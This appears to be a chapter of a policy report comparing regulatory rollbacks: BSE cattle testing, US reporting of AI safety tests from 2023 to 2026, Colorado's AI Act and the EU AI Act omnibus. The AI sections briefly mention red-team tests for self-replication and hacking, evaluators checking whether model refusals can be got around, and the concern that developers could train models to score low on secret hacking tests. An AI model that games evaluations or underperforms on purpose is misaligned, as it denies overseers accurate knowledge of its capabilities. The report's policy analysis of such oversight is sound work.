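In 2011 Britain's National Consumer Federation accepted a minimum testing age of 72 months for cattle but did not accept an end to testing. It warned that it is easy to become complacent when a disease proves rarer than feared, and that families affected by vCJD needed assurance that BSE could not get into food. The UK government replied that removing risky tissue is the main protection for people.

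That is a good answer to the fear of infected meat, since the test could not detect most infected animals anyway, but it does less to address the worry about complacency. Once a country stops testing healthy cattle, the public has to trust that abattoirs remove the tissue properly and that the remaining tests would reveal a problem.

### Later cases

Classical BSE has not quite disappeared. The last case in a current member state was in France in 2016, but Britain, which has since left the EU, found single cases in 2018, 2021, 2024 and 2026. Nonno and colleagues take the first three British cases as evidence that some cattle were exposed to the infection after the stricter feed ban.

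The latest case was a seven-year-old cow that died on a Scottish farm in August 2026 without observed symptoms. A routine test on fallen stock detected the disease. Officials culled 47 related or exposed cattle, all of which tested negative, but investigators could not establish how the cow became infected, according to an official report published on 4 December and described in FarmingUK's *Investigators unable to trace source of Scottish BSE case*.

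Atypical BSE appears at a low, steady rate of 1 to 11 cases a year in the EU. It mostly affects cattle over eight years old, its cause is unclear, and scientists do not know whether people can catch it. In 2024 the EU and Northern Ireland tested 980,624 cattle and found three cases, all atypical and in fallen stock.

The EU did not restore the test on healthy cattle in response to either kind of case. WOAH moved the UK to its lowest risk category in May 2025 despite the 2024 case, and the EU later recognised that status, according to Farmers Weekly's *EU grants UK ‘negligible risk’ status for BSE, boosting exports*.

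Fallen-stock tests keep finding these rare cases, which is reassuring, but most countries no longer test healthy cattle for BSE, so they could not find it there. The long decline before 2013, when they still tested healthy cattle, is better evidence. Nielsen and colleagues estimate that classical BSE in the EU has since continued to fall by about 38% a year, and they expect close to zero detected cases from 2025 to 2029.

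### The remaining tests

Some governments now want to cut the tests on at-risk cattle too. In 2023 WOAH changed its standard to focus on animals with symptoms. In June 2026 Belgium, backed by 11 other states, urged the Commission to reduce testing as quickly as possible. The Council of the European Union's *BSE monitoring in Europe* (2026) sets out their case. The United States tests about 25,000 cattle a year from a herd of 87 million, and following the WOAH standard could cut Belgium's costs by 90%. At the old figure of €45 a test, the EU's 2024 programme cost about €14 million for each case found, roughly the cost per case found at slaughter in 2008.

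Relying on symptoms would miss many more cases than the 2013 change did. Nielsen and colleagues had experts review the records of 55 cases found in the EU and Britain since 2015. The experts judged that the WOAH approach would have selected between 5% and 49% of these cases for testing. None of the EU cases was found because someone reported a sick animal.

The researchers recommend continuing to test fallen stock, but only above a higher age limit. If the EU set that limit at 72 months, and possibly also tested emergency-slaughtered cattle, it could halve its tests and still find about 90% or more of the cases it now detects. This looks like a much better trade-off than copying the American system. According to Belgium's figures, it would also halve the number of samples there.

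Consumer groups oppose cuts to testing. *Food and Feed Safety Simplification Omnibus* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that trust in food depends on finding rare or unusual cases quickly. As part of a wider package on food safety law, the Commission has proposed giving itself power to change the detailed testing rules by delegated act, which would make it easier both to cut tests and to bring them back. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* reported that the member states had agreed their position on the package and hoped for a deal with Parliament by the end of 2026.

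The removal of risky tissue is also under review, and an EFSA panel discussed a draft opinion on it in May 2026 (EFSA's *173rd AHAW Panel Plenary meeting* (2026)). Nielsen and colleagues advise the Commission to consider any changes to testing and to these other controls together, since officials relied partly on the removal of that tissue to justify ending the test on healthy cattle.

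## Reporting AI safety tests to the United States government, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then the government had carried out one compulsory survey and had proposed, but not adopted, a rule for regular reports. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which companies may give the government up to 30 days to test a new model before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but it was also voluntary, so only the 2025 revocation withdrew a requirement.

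### What the 2023 order required

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose AI models that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security or public health.

Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as an addition or multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

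Developers had to describe their training plans and how they protected their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's output. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, a company had to report any red-team tests it had run on whether its model could copy itself or help people obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or manipulate events.

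The order did not plainly require companies to run any of these tests, so a company that tested little had little to report. Officials also could not block a model that did badly. Companies therefore only had to share their self-assessments with the government, a much weaker requirement than premarket review.

The legal basis for the reporting requirement was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry to prepare for national defence. The Commerce Department therefore had to justify the safety reports mainly on military grounds. It argued, for example, that the government needed to know whether AI models were reliable enough to build into weapons and intelligence equipment.

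### One survey and an unfinished rule

The Commerce Department sent AI developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. The survey collected information only once, although Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, quoted by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, said companies would have to share safety data every time they trained a new large language model. The department planned to require regular reports through a new rule.

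Commerce proposed that rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Every three months, a company would tell the department about any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months. Commerce would then send questions, including some about red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

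Commerce estimated that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds. It also noted that "all or virtually all models in use" had been trained with less computing power than the threshold for models, so the rule would mostly have applied to models not yet released. The comment period closed in October 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule.

When Trump took office, the government had collected one round of answers and had no system for collecting more. The Defense Production Act generally keeps such answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the survey revealed anything dangerous. As with the outside audits at chemical plants, the government withdrew the requirement before it produced much evidence of whether it worked.

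### Reasons for the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order and 77 other orders and memoranda in a single executive order. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists Biden's order between one on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the introduction, Trump criticises diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy but does not mention AI.

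Three days later, the White House gave its reasons in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025). It said Biden's order had set "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership in technology. A new order directed agencies to revise or rescind any action under Biden's order that was inconsistent with that leadership.

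The burden on companies is a weak reason for ending the reports. Commerce estimated that its rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee. Even if only five companies had to report, each would need about half a year of one employee's time, which is very little for a developer of the largest models. But the order did much more than require these reports. It also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud computing companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, so the White House may have meant the burden of the whole order.

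The fact sheet also accused Biden of imposing "government control" over AI development. The reporting duty gave officials no such control, but the concern had some basis, because a government that knows who is training which models, and how those models perform in safety tests, already has much of the information it would need to run a licensing system. The reports would also have given the government valuable company secrets. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

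### The testing institute that survived

The revocation did not close the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST in 2023. The institute tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers, so it could continue without the reporting duty. It had announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. These gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer.

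In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". But CAISI continued largely the same work, testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan gave it the lead on national security evaluations.

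CAISI provides better evidence about the models it tests than the 2023 reports would have, because its evaluators test the models themselves. Developers often give them versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets the evaluators check whether a model that refuses to write malicious code could still write it if someone got around the refusal. But no law requires developers to take part, and CAISI has no permanent legal standing.

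The agreements also did not cover everything the reporting duty had covered. For example, they gave the government no general information about who owned large computing clusters. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had no announced agreement until May 2026, more than 15 months after the revocation.

### Mythos and the draft order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model markedly better at hacking than earlier ones, and withheld it from the public. CIO Dive reported that the model's debut forced the administration to consider a new role for the government in evaluating AI. By 4 May news outlets were reporting that the White House might issue an executive order requiring reviews of AI models before release.

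The next day CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI also said it had renegotiated its existing agreements to fit the administration's priorities and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

The draft executive order that followed was voluntary and would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before release. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to hinder America's lead over China.

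Fortune (2026) attributes the reversal to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March. Sacks called Trump that day, and the press reported similar calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models. Musk publicly denied pressing the administration to drop the order, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI, by contrast, reportedly supported the draft (SiliconANGLE, *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback*, 2026).

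Some people familiar with the plans told Nextgov/FCW that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). That may have contributed to the postponement, but Trump's own remarks and the later change to the text fit the lobbying account better.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 twelve days later. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. A separate clause states that nothing in this part of the order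 authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for new models.

| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | No |
| What does the company provide? | Reports, including results of its own tests | Access to the model |
| Who runs the tests? | The company | The government |
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a published computing threshold | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
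| Which risks does it cover? | Biological weapons, hacking, manipulation of events, self-replication | Hacking |
| How long is the review? | None | Up to 30 days (90 in the draft) |

Commentators disagreed about how much the draft had changed. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* described a "significantly pared-back vision". But *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, on the blog thezvi, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who found the text almost identical to the leaked draft apart from the shorter review. Neil Chilson, another commentator there, said that the leaked draft had rejected compulsory licensing too. Ball and Chilson are probably right about the text, but the shorter review mattered a lot to companies. Sacks called it a "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases.

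### Which changes were rollbacks

The 2025 revocation of Biden's order was a rollback, since the order was in force and Commerce had used it to compel answers. The quarterly reporting rule was only a proposal, so abandoning it was not a rollback, though the rule would have made the reporting duty much more useful. The revocation removed the instruction that the rule depended on.

Nothing in the 2026 drafting counts as a rollback. The government never adopted the compulsory review that newspapers reported in early May, and the cut from 90 days to 30 came before Trump signed the order. The signed order added a voluntary check to the rules in force at the start of 2026.

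Weakening the draft may still have made more practical difference than the rollback. Biden's order would have required some paperwork from companies, whereas a 90-day review could have delayed a valuable product and would have given evaluators three times as long to find problems. Counting only the withdrawal of adopted requirements therefore misses some of industry's influence, because companies that can weaken a rule before officials adopt it have less need to seek its repeal later.

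Democrats saw the 2026 order as a belated admission that the revocation had been a mistake. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told CyberScoop that the administration was redoing "something it hastily dismantled in its first year". His criticism is fair in that the government again wanted to see models before release, but the administration did not restore the duty to report, and CAISI had been testing models throughout.

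### Delay, China and self-testing

The main argument against a long review is that it would help China. Sacks believes the United States is racing China to build advanced AI and that federal regulation would slow American companies down. This is a serious objection to a 90-day wait, which may be longer than a whole product cycle, but a poor one to the 2023 reports, which did not delay anything.

People can also easily overestimate how much a shorter wait would slow developers. A developer can keep training its next model while the government examines the current one, so the wait delays sales and use more than research. A 30-day review might cause no delay at all if the developer would spend that month on its own safety tests anyway.

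Ball raised a different objection, asking what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. They may not change the model much, but if it can find a flaw in the software that runs a hospital or a power grid, the hospital or grid operator can fix the flaw before criminals get the same model. The order tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs. Thirty days may be too short, and the Congressional Research Service lists an overly short review as a possible gap, along with developers declining to take part and a narrow definition of covered models.

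Supporters of government testing do not want developers to be the only judges of their own models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argues that companies building such powerful technology "should not be operating on the honor system". *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) similarly argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on faith in institutions. Developers have good reason to find flaws themselves, because a dangerous release would damage them, but pressure to meet release deadlines can outweigh this.

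Private auditors could provide some independence, but Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat whose bill would make government reviews mandatory, argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). His point about clearances is strongest for tests involving hacking and weapons, where the most useful questions may be secret.

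The best argument against compulsory testing is that the government could abuse it. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, supports testing but called the implications of compulsory licensing "deeply concerning". He and Warner worried that officials might use the voluntary programme to punish or pressure companies for political reasons.

Anthropic's experience makes this worry about political misuse plausible. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its model's restrictions on autonomous weapons. The next month CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, lost his job after four days, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials had been concerned about his past work at Anthropic. An independent testing body with published rules would reduce the danger of political misuse, but creating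 one would require a statute.

### Whether companies can really refuse

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that the 2026 order is a compulsory licence in practice, because a leading developer that refused to take part would risk its relations with the government. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman notes that companies that want federal business will need to take part. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use its early access to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers.

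According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer that knows this can happen has a strong reason to cooperate in advance.

Informal pressure is a poor substitute for a legal duty. Biden's order required every company above the threshold to provide the same information, whereas pressure works best on companies that want government contracts or fear retaliation. Officials can also apply pressure unevenly or drop it without telling anyone, so a later weakening is hard to detect.

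### Vetting since June

The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in early August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), weeks after AI agents had breached several companies. Officials had not disclosed the document, how they would measure models or when testing would begin (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

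Hiding the test questions makes sense because developers who know them can train a model to score low on hacking. Michael Barr warned that banks could similarly game a published stress test. Hiding the threshold and the procedure is harder to justify. Ball pointed out that most AI company staff have no security clearance, so researchers may not know whether their own model is covered. Without a public framework, outsiders also cannot tell whether the government has reviewed a given model or what the review found.

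According to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Independent en Español, CAISI had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems were no longer public. The director who replaced Burns resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST in temporary charge. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its acronym is now CAISSI, because Trump ordered agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

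Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, since a better-funded centre could test more models and still not publish the results.

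On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord on controls and outside audits for frontier models. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects that such promises could gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

In early December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed to hire its own external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the same January date. In Gujarat, letting companies hire their own auditors produced many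 false reports.

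## Colorado's AI Act and the European Union's rules for high-risk AI

In 2024 Colorado and the European Union (EU) each passed a law requiring checks on AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. In 2026, before either set of checks took effect, Colorado repealed its version and the EU postponed most of its own by 16 months. Statutes like these are usually harder to withdraw than an executive order like President Biden's. The EU kept its safety-testing requirements for the most capable AI models.

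### What Colorado required in 2024

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, was meant to stop AI systems from unlawfully discriminating by age, race, sex, disability and similar characteristics. It covered any system that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about education, employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Companies that built such systems (developers) and those that used them (deployers) had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination.

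The main check in Colorado's AI Act was the impact assessment. An employer with 200 staff that bought software to rank job applicants, for example, would have had to write down, or hire a contractor to write down, what the software was for, what data it used, whether it posed a foreseeable risk of discrimination and what the employer had done about that risk. The employer would have had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any major change to the software. It would also have needed a risk management programme and a yearly review to check that the software was not discriminating.

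The employer did this assessment itself, and the requirements were undemanding in some respects. The Act required the employer to list any metrics it used to evaluate the software but did not clearly require it to measure anything, just as Biden's order had not clearly required safety tests. The employer had to give the assessment to the attorney general only on request, and even then the public could not see it.

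Under Colorado's act, an employer that followed the rules was legally presumed to have taken reasonable care, and one that discovered discrimination had to tell the attorney general within 90 days. Before selling a system, developers had to tell customers how they had evaluated it for discrimination. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the assessment if they did not train the system on their own data and met a few other conditions.

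### From delay to repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 with reservations. The National Law Review reported that he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. He soon joined its main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, and Attorney General Phil Weiser in a public letter promising to revise it.

Talks between businesses and consumer groups failed in the 2025 regular session, so Polis put the Act on the agenda of a special session that August. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* reports that the special session drew four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists. Legislators announced a deal, but lobbyists defeated it within half a day. Legislators then postponed the Act's start to 30 June 2026.

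One reason for the delay was the cost to the state. According to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*, the state budget director estimated the cost at $2.5 million to $5 million a year and Polis at up to $6 million. Even Polis's figure is less than 1% of the $750 million budget gap that the session was mainly meant to close (The Colorado Sun, 2025), so the state's own costs were a weak reason for delay. The estimates do not include costs to private companies, which were the larger complaint.

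In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act, arguing that it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Rodriguez introduced a replacement bill on 1 May, based on a framework from a working group that Polis had convened. It passed in less than two weeks, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate (The Colorado Sun, 2026). Polis signed it in mid-May.

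### What the replacement removed

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removed the duties to look for discrimination in advance but kept most of the duties to inform people. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk management programme | Deployers | Removed |
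| Impact assessment | Deployers, every year and after major changes | Removed |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Developer's information for customers | Included how it had evaluated the system | Kept, but without the evaluation |
| Notice that AI is in use | Before the decision | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Required | Kept, within 30 days |
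| Chance to correct personal data | Required | Kept |
| Human review of an unfavourable decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The new act confirms that developers and deployers can still be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination law, and it voids contracts that shift the cost of their own violations onto someone else. It also defines human review more strictly than the 2024 Act did, requiring reviewers to have training and the authority to overrule the software. But until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

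The remaining duties are a poor way to find discrimination, which usually shows up only across many decisions. Suppose the software recommends 50 of every 100 men who apply and 40 of every 100 equally qualified women. A rejected woman can learn what kinds of data the software used and correct any errors, but her file may not contain any. Someone has to compare the two groups to see the problem. The 2024 Act gave the employer a legal reason to make that comparison every year, but now it has a reason to do so only if it is worried about a lawsuit.

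### Who pressed for the change

The impact assessments were one of the most criticised parts of the 2024 Act. Rodriguez told the Denver Post that removing them had been "the big piece" for venture capitalists and start-ups, which would find compliance harder than large AI firms would (*After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite*, carried by the Miami Herald, 2026). He privately tried to bring the assessments back in 2026 but gave up because it would have broken the deal. Hospitals, schools and technology trade groups had also lobbied over the Act. Polis had supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws.

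A December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws was probably not the most important cause of the repeal, although Mondaq suggests it may have been. Colorado's leaders had promised in 2024 to revise the Act, and the first delay came four months before the order. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also links the repeal to the EU's agreement to delay its own rules, but negotiators reached that agreement on 7 May, six days after Rodriguez introduced his bill. Federal pressure probably did more to end the dispute than to start it, because by late April a court had blocked the law that consumer groups were defending.

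That may be why so few of them opposed the replacement. The civil liberties group ACLU and the state Chamber of Commerce spoke in favour, and The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026) reported that nobody testified against it at its first hearing. Representative Javier Mabrey said it did "nowhere near enough" but voted for it because some regulation was better than none. EPIC, a privacy group, criticised the loss of "important safety and testing requirements" and the many exemptions in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). For example, most of the new duties do not apply to health care providers' decisions about patients.

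Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University called dropping the assessments "the wrong choice" because they can catch bias before it harms anyone. Jim Samuel of Rutgers University preferred the new approach, arguing that AI learns from biased human data and can never be free of bias, so it is better to give people an explanation when a system rejects them. Samuel is right that no assessment can remove all bias, but the 2024 Act required only reasonable care. An explanation also comes after the harm, and only people who suspect a problem are likely to pursue it.

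The public does not seem to have wanted weaker rules. In a national Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, 74% of respondents said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The poll did not ask about impact assessments, but the general mood differed from the one New Hampshire legislators described when they ended car inspections.

### How the EU checks a high-risk system

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers software that ranks job applicants, but it puts most of the burden on the maker, whereas Colorado had put it on the employer. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses for which AI systems generally count as high-risk. The maker of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it.

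1. The maker identifies how the software could harm applicants, for instance by marking down people who took time off to raise children. It tests the software against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and reduces the risks it finds.
2. It examines the training data for bias.
3. It writes the technical documentation and instructions, makes the software keep automatic logs, and designs it so that a person can oversee and override the rankings.
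4. It sets up a quality management system, the internal procedures that keep later versions up to standard.
5. It compares all of this with the Act's requirements. This step is the conformity assessment itself, and the maker's own staff can do it.
6. It signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product, registers it in an EU database and keeps the documents for ten years. A substantial change to the software means a new assessment.

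Under the EU rules, no outside body examines hiring software before it goes on sale, though a national authority can demand the documents later. The procedure is therefore a self-assessment, like Colorado's, but it is more demanding because the maker has to run tests.

Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces from a distance, may need an outside assessor. Their makers can assess the systems themselves if they fully follow harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If those standards do not exist, an outside body must do the assessment.

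AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the existing assessment procedure for those products, which often involves an outside body. The EU's AI Act does not add an outside assessment where product law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards.

### The 2026 omnibus

These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus" on AI, part of a wider programme to simplify EU law. In its first version, the duties would have started once the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than set final dates. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed start dates.

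Negotiators failed to agree in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but reached a deal on 7 May, which the European Commission announced that day in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The Council gave final approval on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

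| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in Annex III, including hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

According to the regulation, the delay was mainly because standards and guidance were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise the system. Starting on time would therefore have raised companies' costs too much and risked making the rules less effective.

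The missing standards are a good reason to delay the rules for biometric systems. Without standards, their makers would have needed an outside assessor, and member states were also late in setting up the system for approving assessors, so some makers might have been unable to sell their products legally. The reason is weaker for hiring software, whose makers could have assessed it themselves without standards. But they would have had to guess what counted as an "appropriate" level of accuracy under the Act, and might have had to redo the work once the standards came out.

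Governments also caused part of the problem they cited, because some had not set up their authorities in time. The Council, where these governments sit, then voted to postpone the rules. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported critics' view that Europe was "caving in to Big Tech". Standards were missing, but the omnibus also made changes that had little to do with them. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, which decides whether AI in a product counts as high-risk, and simplified quality management for small and medium-sized firms.

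### The attempt to exempt industrial products

The April talks nearly collapsed over AI in industrial products. *LLMs on Lockdown*, a newsletter article (Jordamøn, 2026), reports that German chancellor Friedrich Merz personally lobbied to remove regulated product sectors from the AI Act entirely and won the backing of France and Italy. EU documents do not describe this lobbying, but the final text is consistent with the account because it grants part of what Merz reportedly sought.

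Only machinery moved out of the main part of the EU's AI Act. Machinery makers will instead follow the EU's machinery regulation, to which the Commission must add AI requirements. These must give a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. Protection is supposed to stay the same, but that now depends on the Commission writing the requirements well and on time.

Other products, such as medical devices, stay under the AI Act. By August 2027 the Commission must identify where existing product law gives equal protection, and it may then limit the Act's duties there. The Council of the EU had described the Commission setting these limits through implementing acts, but the final text requires delegated acts, which Parliament can block. Parliament could therefore reject any limit sought by the sectors that wanted a full exemption.

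### What the EU kept

The omnibus did not weaken the main duties on general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document how they built each model and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and test them, including with attacks meant to make them misbehave. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

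The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The omnibus removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice for these models generally binding, but developers can still use a code to show that they comply.

In other areas the omnibus made the law stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising more systems, including most of those that a company builds on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group. Supervision of these products will therefore not depend on how quickly national authorities start work.

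Lawmakers probably had several reasons for keeping the model duties, though they did not explain the choice in the regulation. The duties had already applied for almost a year when Parliament and the Council adopted the omnibus, so a delay would have meant suspending rules that companies were following. A code of practice published in July 2025 gave developers the practical guidance that makers of high-risk systems lacked. The Commission supervises the models itself and did not have to wait for 27 national authorities.

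The testing duties also fall on a small number of companies, many of them American. The high-risk rules affect thousands of European manufacturers and software firms, which can lobby their own governments, as German industry seems to have done. Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model may also have helped preserve the testing duties, but it cannot be the main explanation, because the Commission had proposed leaving them unchanged about five months before Mythos appeared.

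### Repeal and delay compared

Colorado repealed its impact assessment requirement before companies had to follow it in practice. The 2026 act does not replace the old text until 1 January 2027, so the assessments appear to have been legally required for the second half of 2026. But only the attorney general, Phil Weiser, could enforce them, and Lowenstein Sandler reported that he had said he would not do so that summer. Companies therefore had little reason to expect a penalty, and the state learned nothing about whether the assessments would have found discrimination. EPA's rescission of its 2017 audit rule had the same result.

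The EU kept its duty but moved the start date to December 2027. The duty will take effect then unless Parliament and the Council pass another law. That is harder than passing a law in Colorado, where opponents needed only a majority in the state legislature and the governor's signature.

For some systems, the EU's delay amounts to a permanent exemption. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that went on sale before the start date unless its maker later changes its design significantly. Hiring software first sold in November 2027 can stay on the market without a conformity assessment, while the same software first sold a month later needs one. The original start date was August 2026, so the delay exempts another 16 months of new products. The exemption also gives makers a reason to launch early and to avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make the software fairer. Makers and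 users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

How much this matters depends on how often the software changes. A company that rebuilds its ranking model every year will soon have to do the assessment, but one that sells a stable product may never have to. Under the regulation, the grace period also covers further copies of the same type and model, so a maker can keep selling an old version to new customers.

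The delay might also lead to repeal, as it did in Colorado. American regulators repeatedly postponed the auditor's check on small companies' controls until Congress dropped it, and EPA delayed its first audit rule before rescinding it. These examples all come from rules that governments eventually withdrew, so they cannot show how often delays end in repeal. But they illustrate why delaying a new duty is risky, since its opponents can organise before its supporters have any results to cite.

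Colorado postponed its Act to give legislators time to rewrite it, so the repeal was no surprise. The EU postponed its rules because the supporting standards and guidance were not ready, a reason that outsiders can check. The regulation directs the Commission to have them ready in time, partly to avoid further delays. If they are ready by late 2027, a second postponement will be hard to justify on the same grounds. Otherwise, companies will be able to make the same argument again, and industry experts, who help write the standards, will have had some influence over the timing.

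## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Officials first weakened most of these requirements within ten years of adopting them, and more than half within about two years. The eighth case has two rows because Colorado repealed its checks on AI in hiring and similar decisions, while the EU postponed its own.

| Case | Legal instrument | Years to first weakening | Form of rollback | Stated reason | Evidence at the time | Known result |
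|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary supplements | US statute | 36 | Repeal for a class of products | Supplements are safe and improve health | One serious outbreak, probably from contamination | Ephedra on sale until 2004; overall effect unknown |
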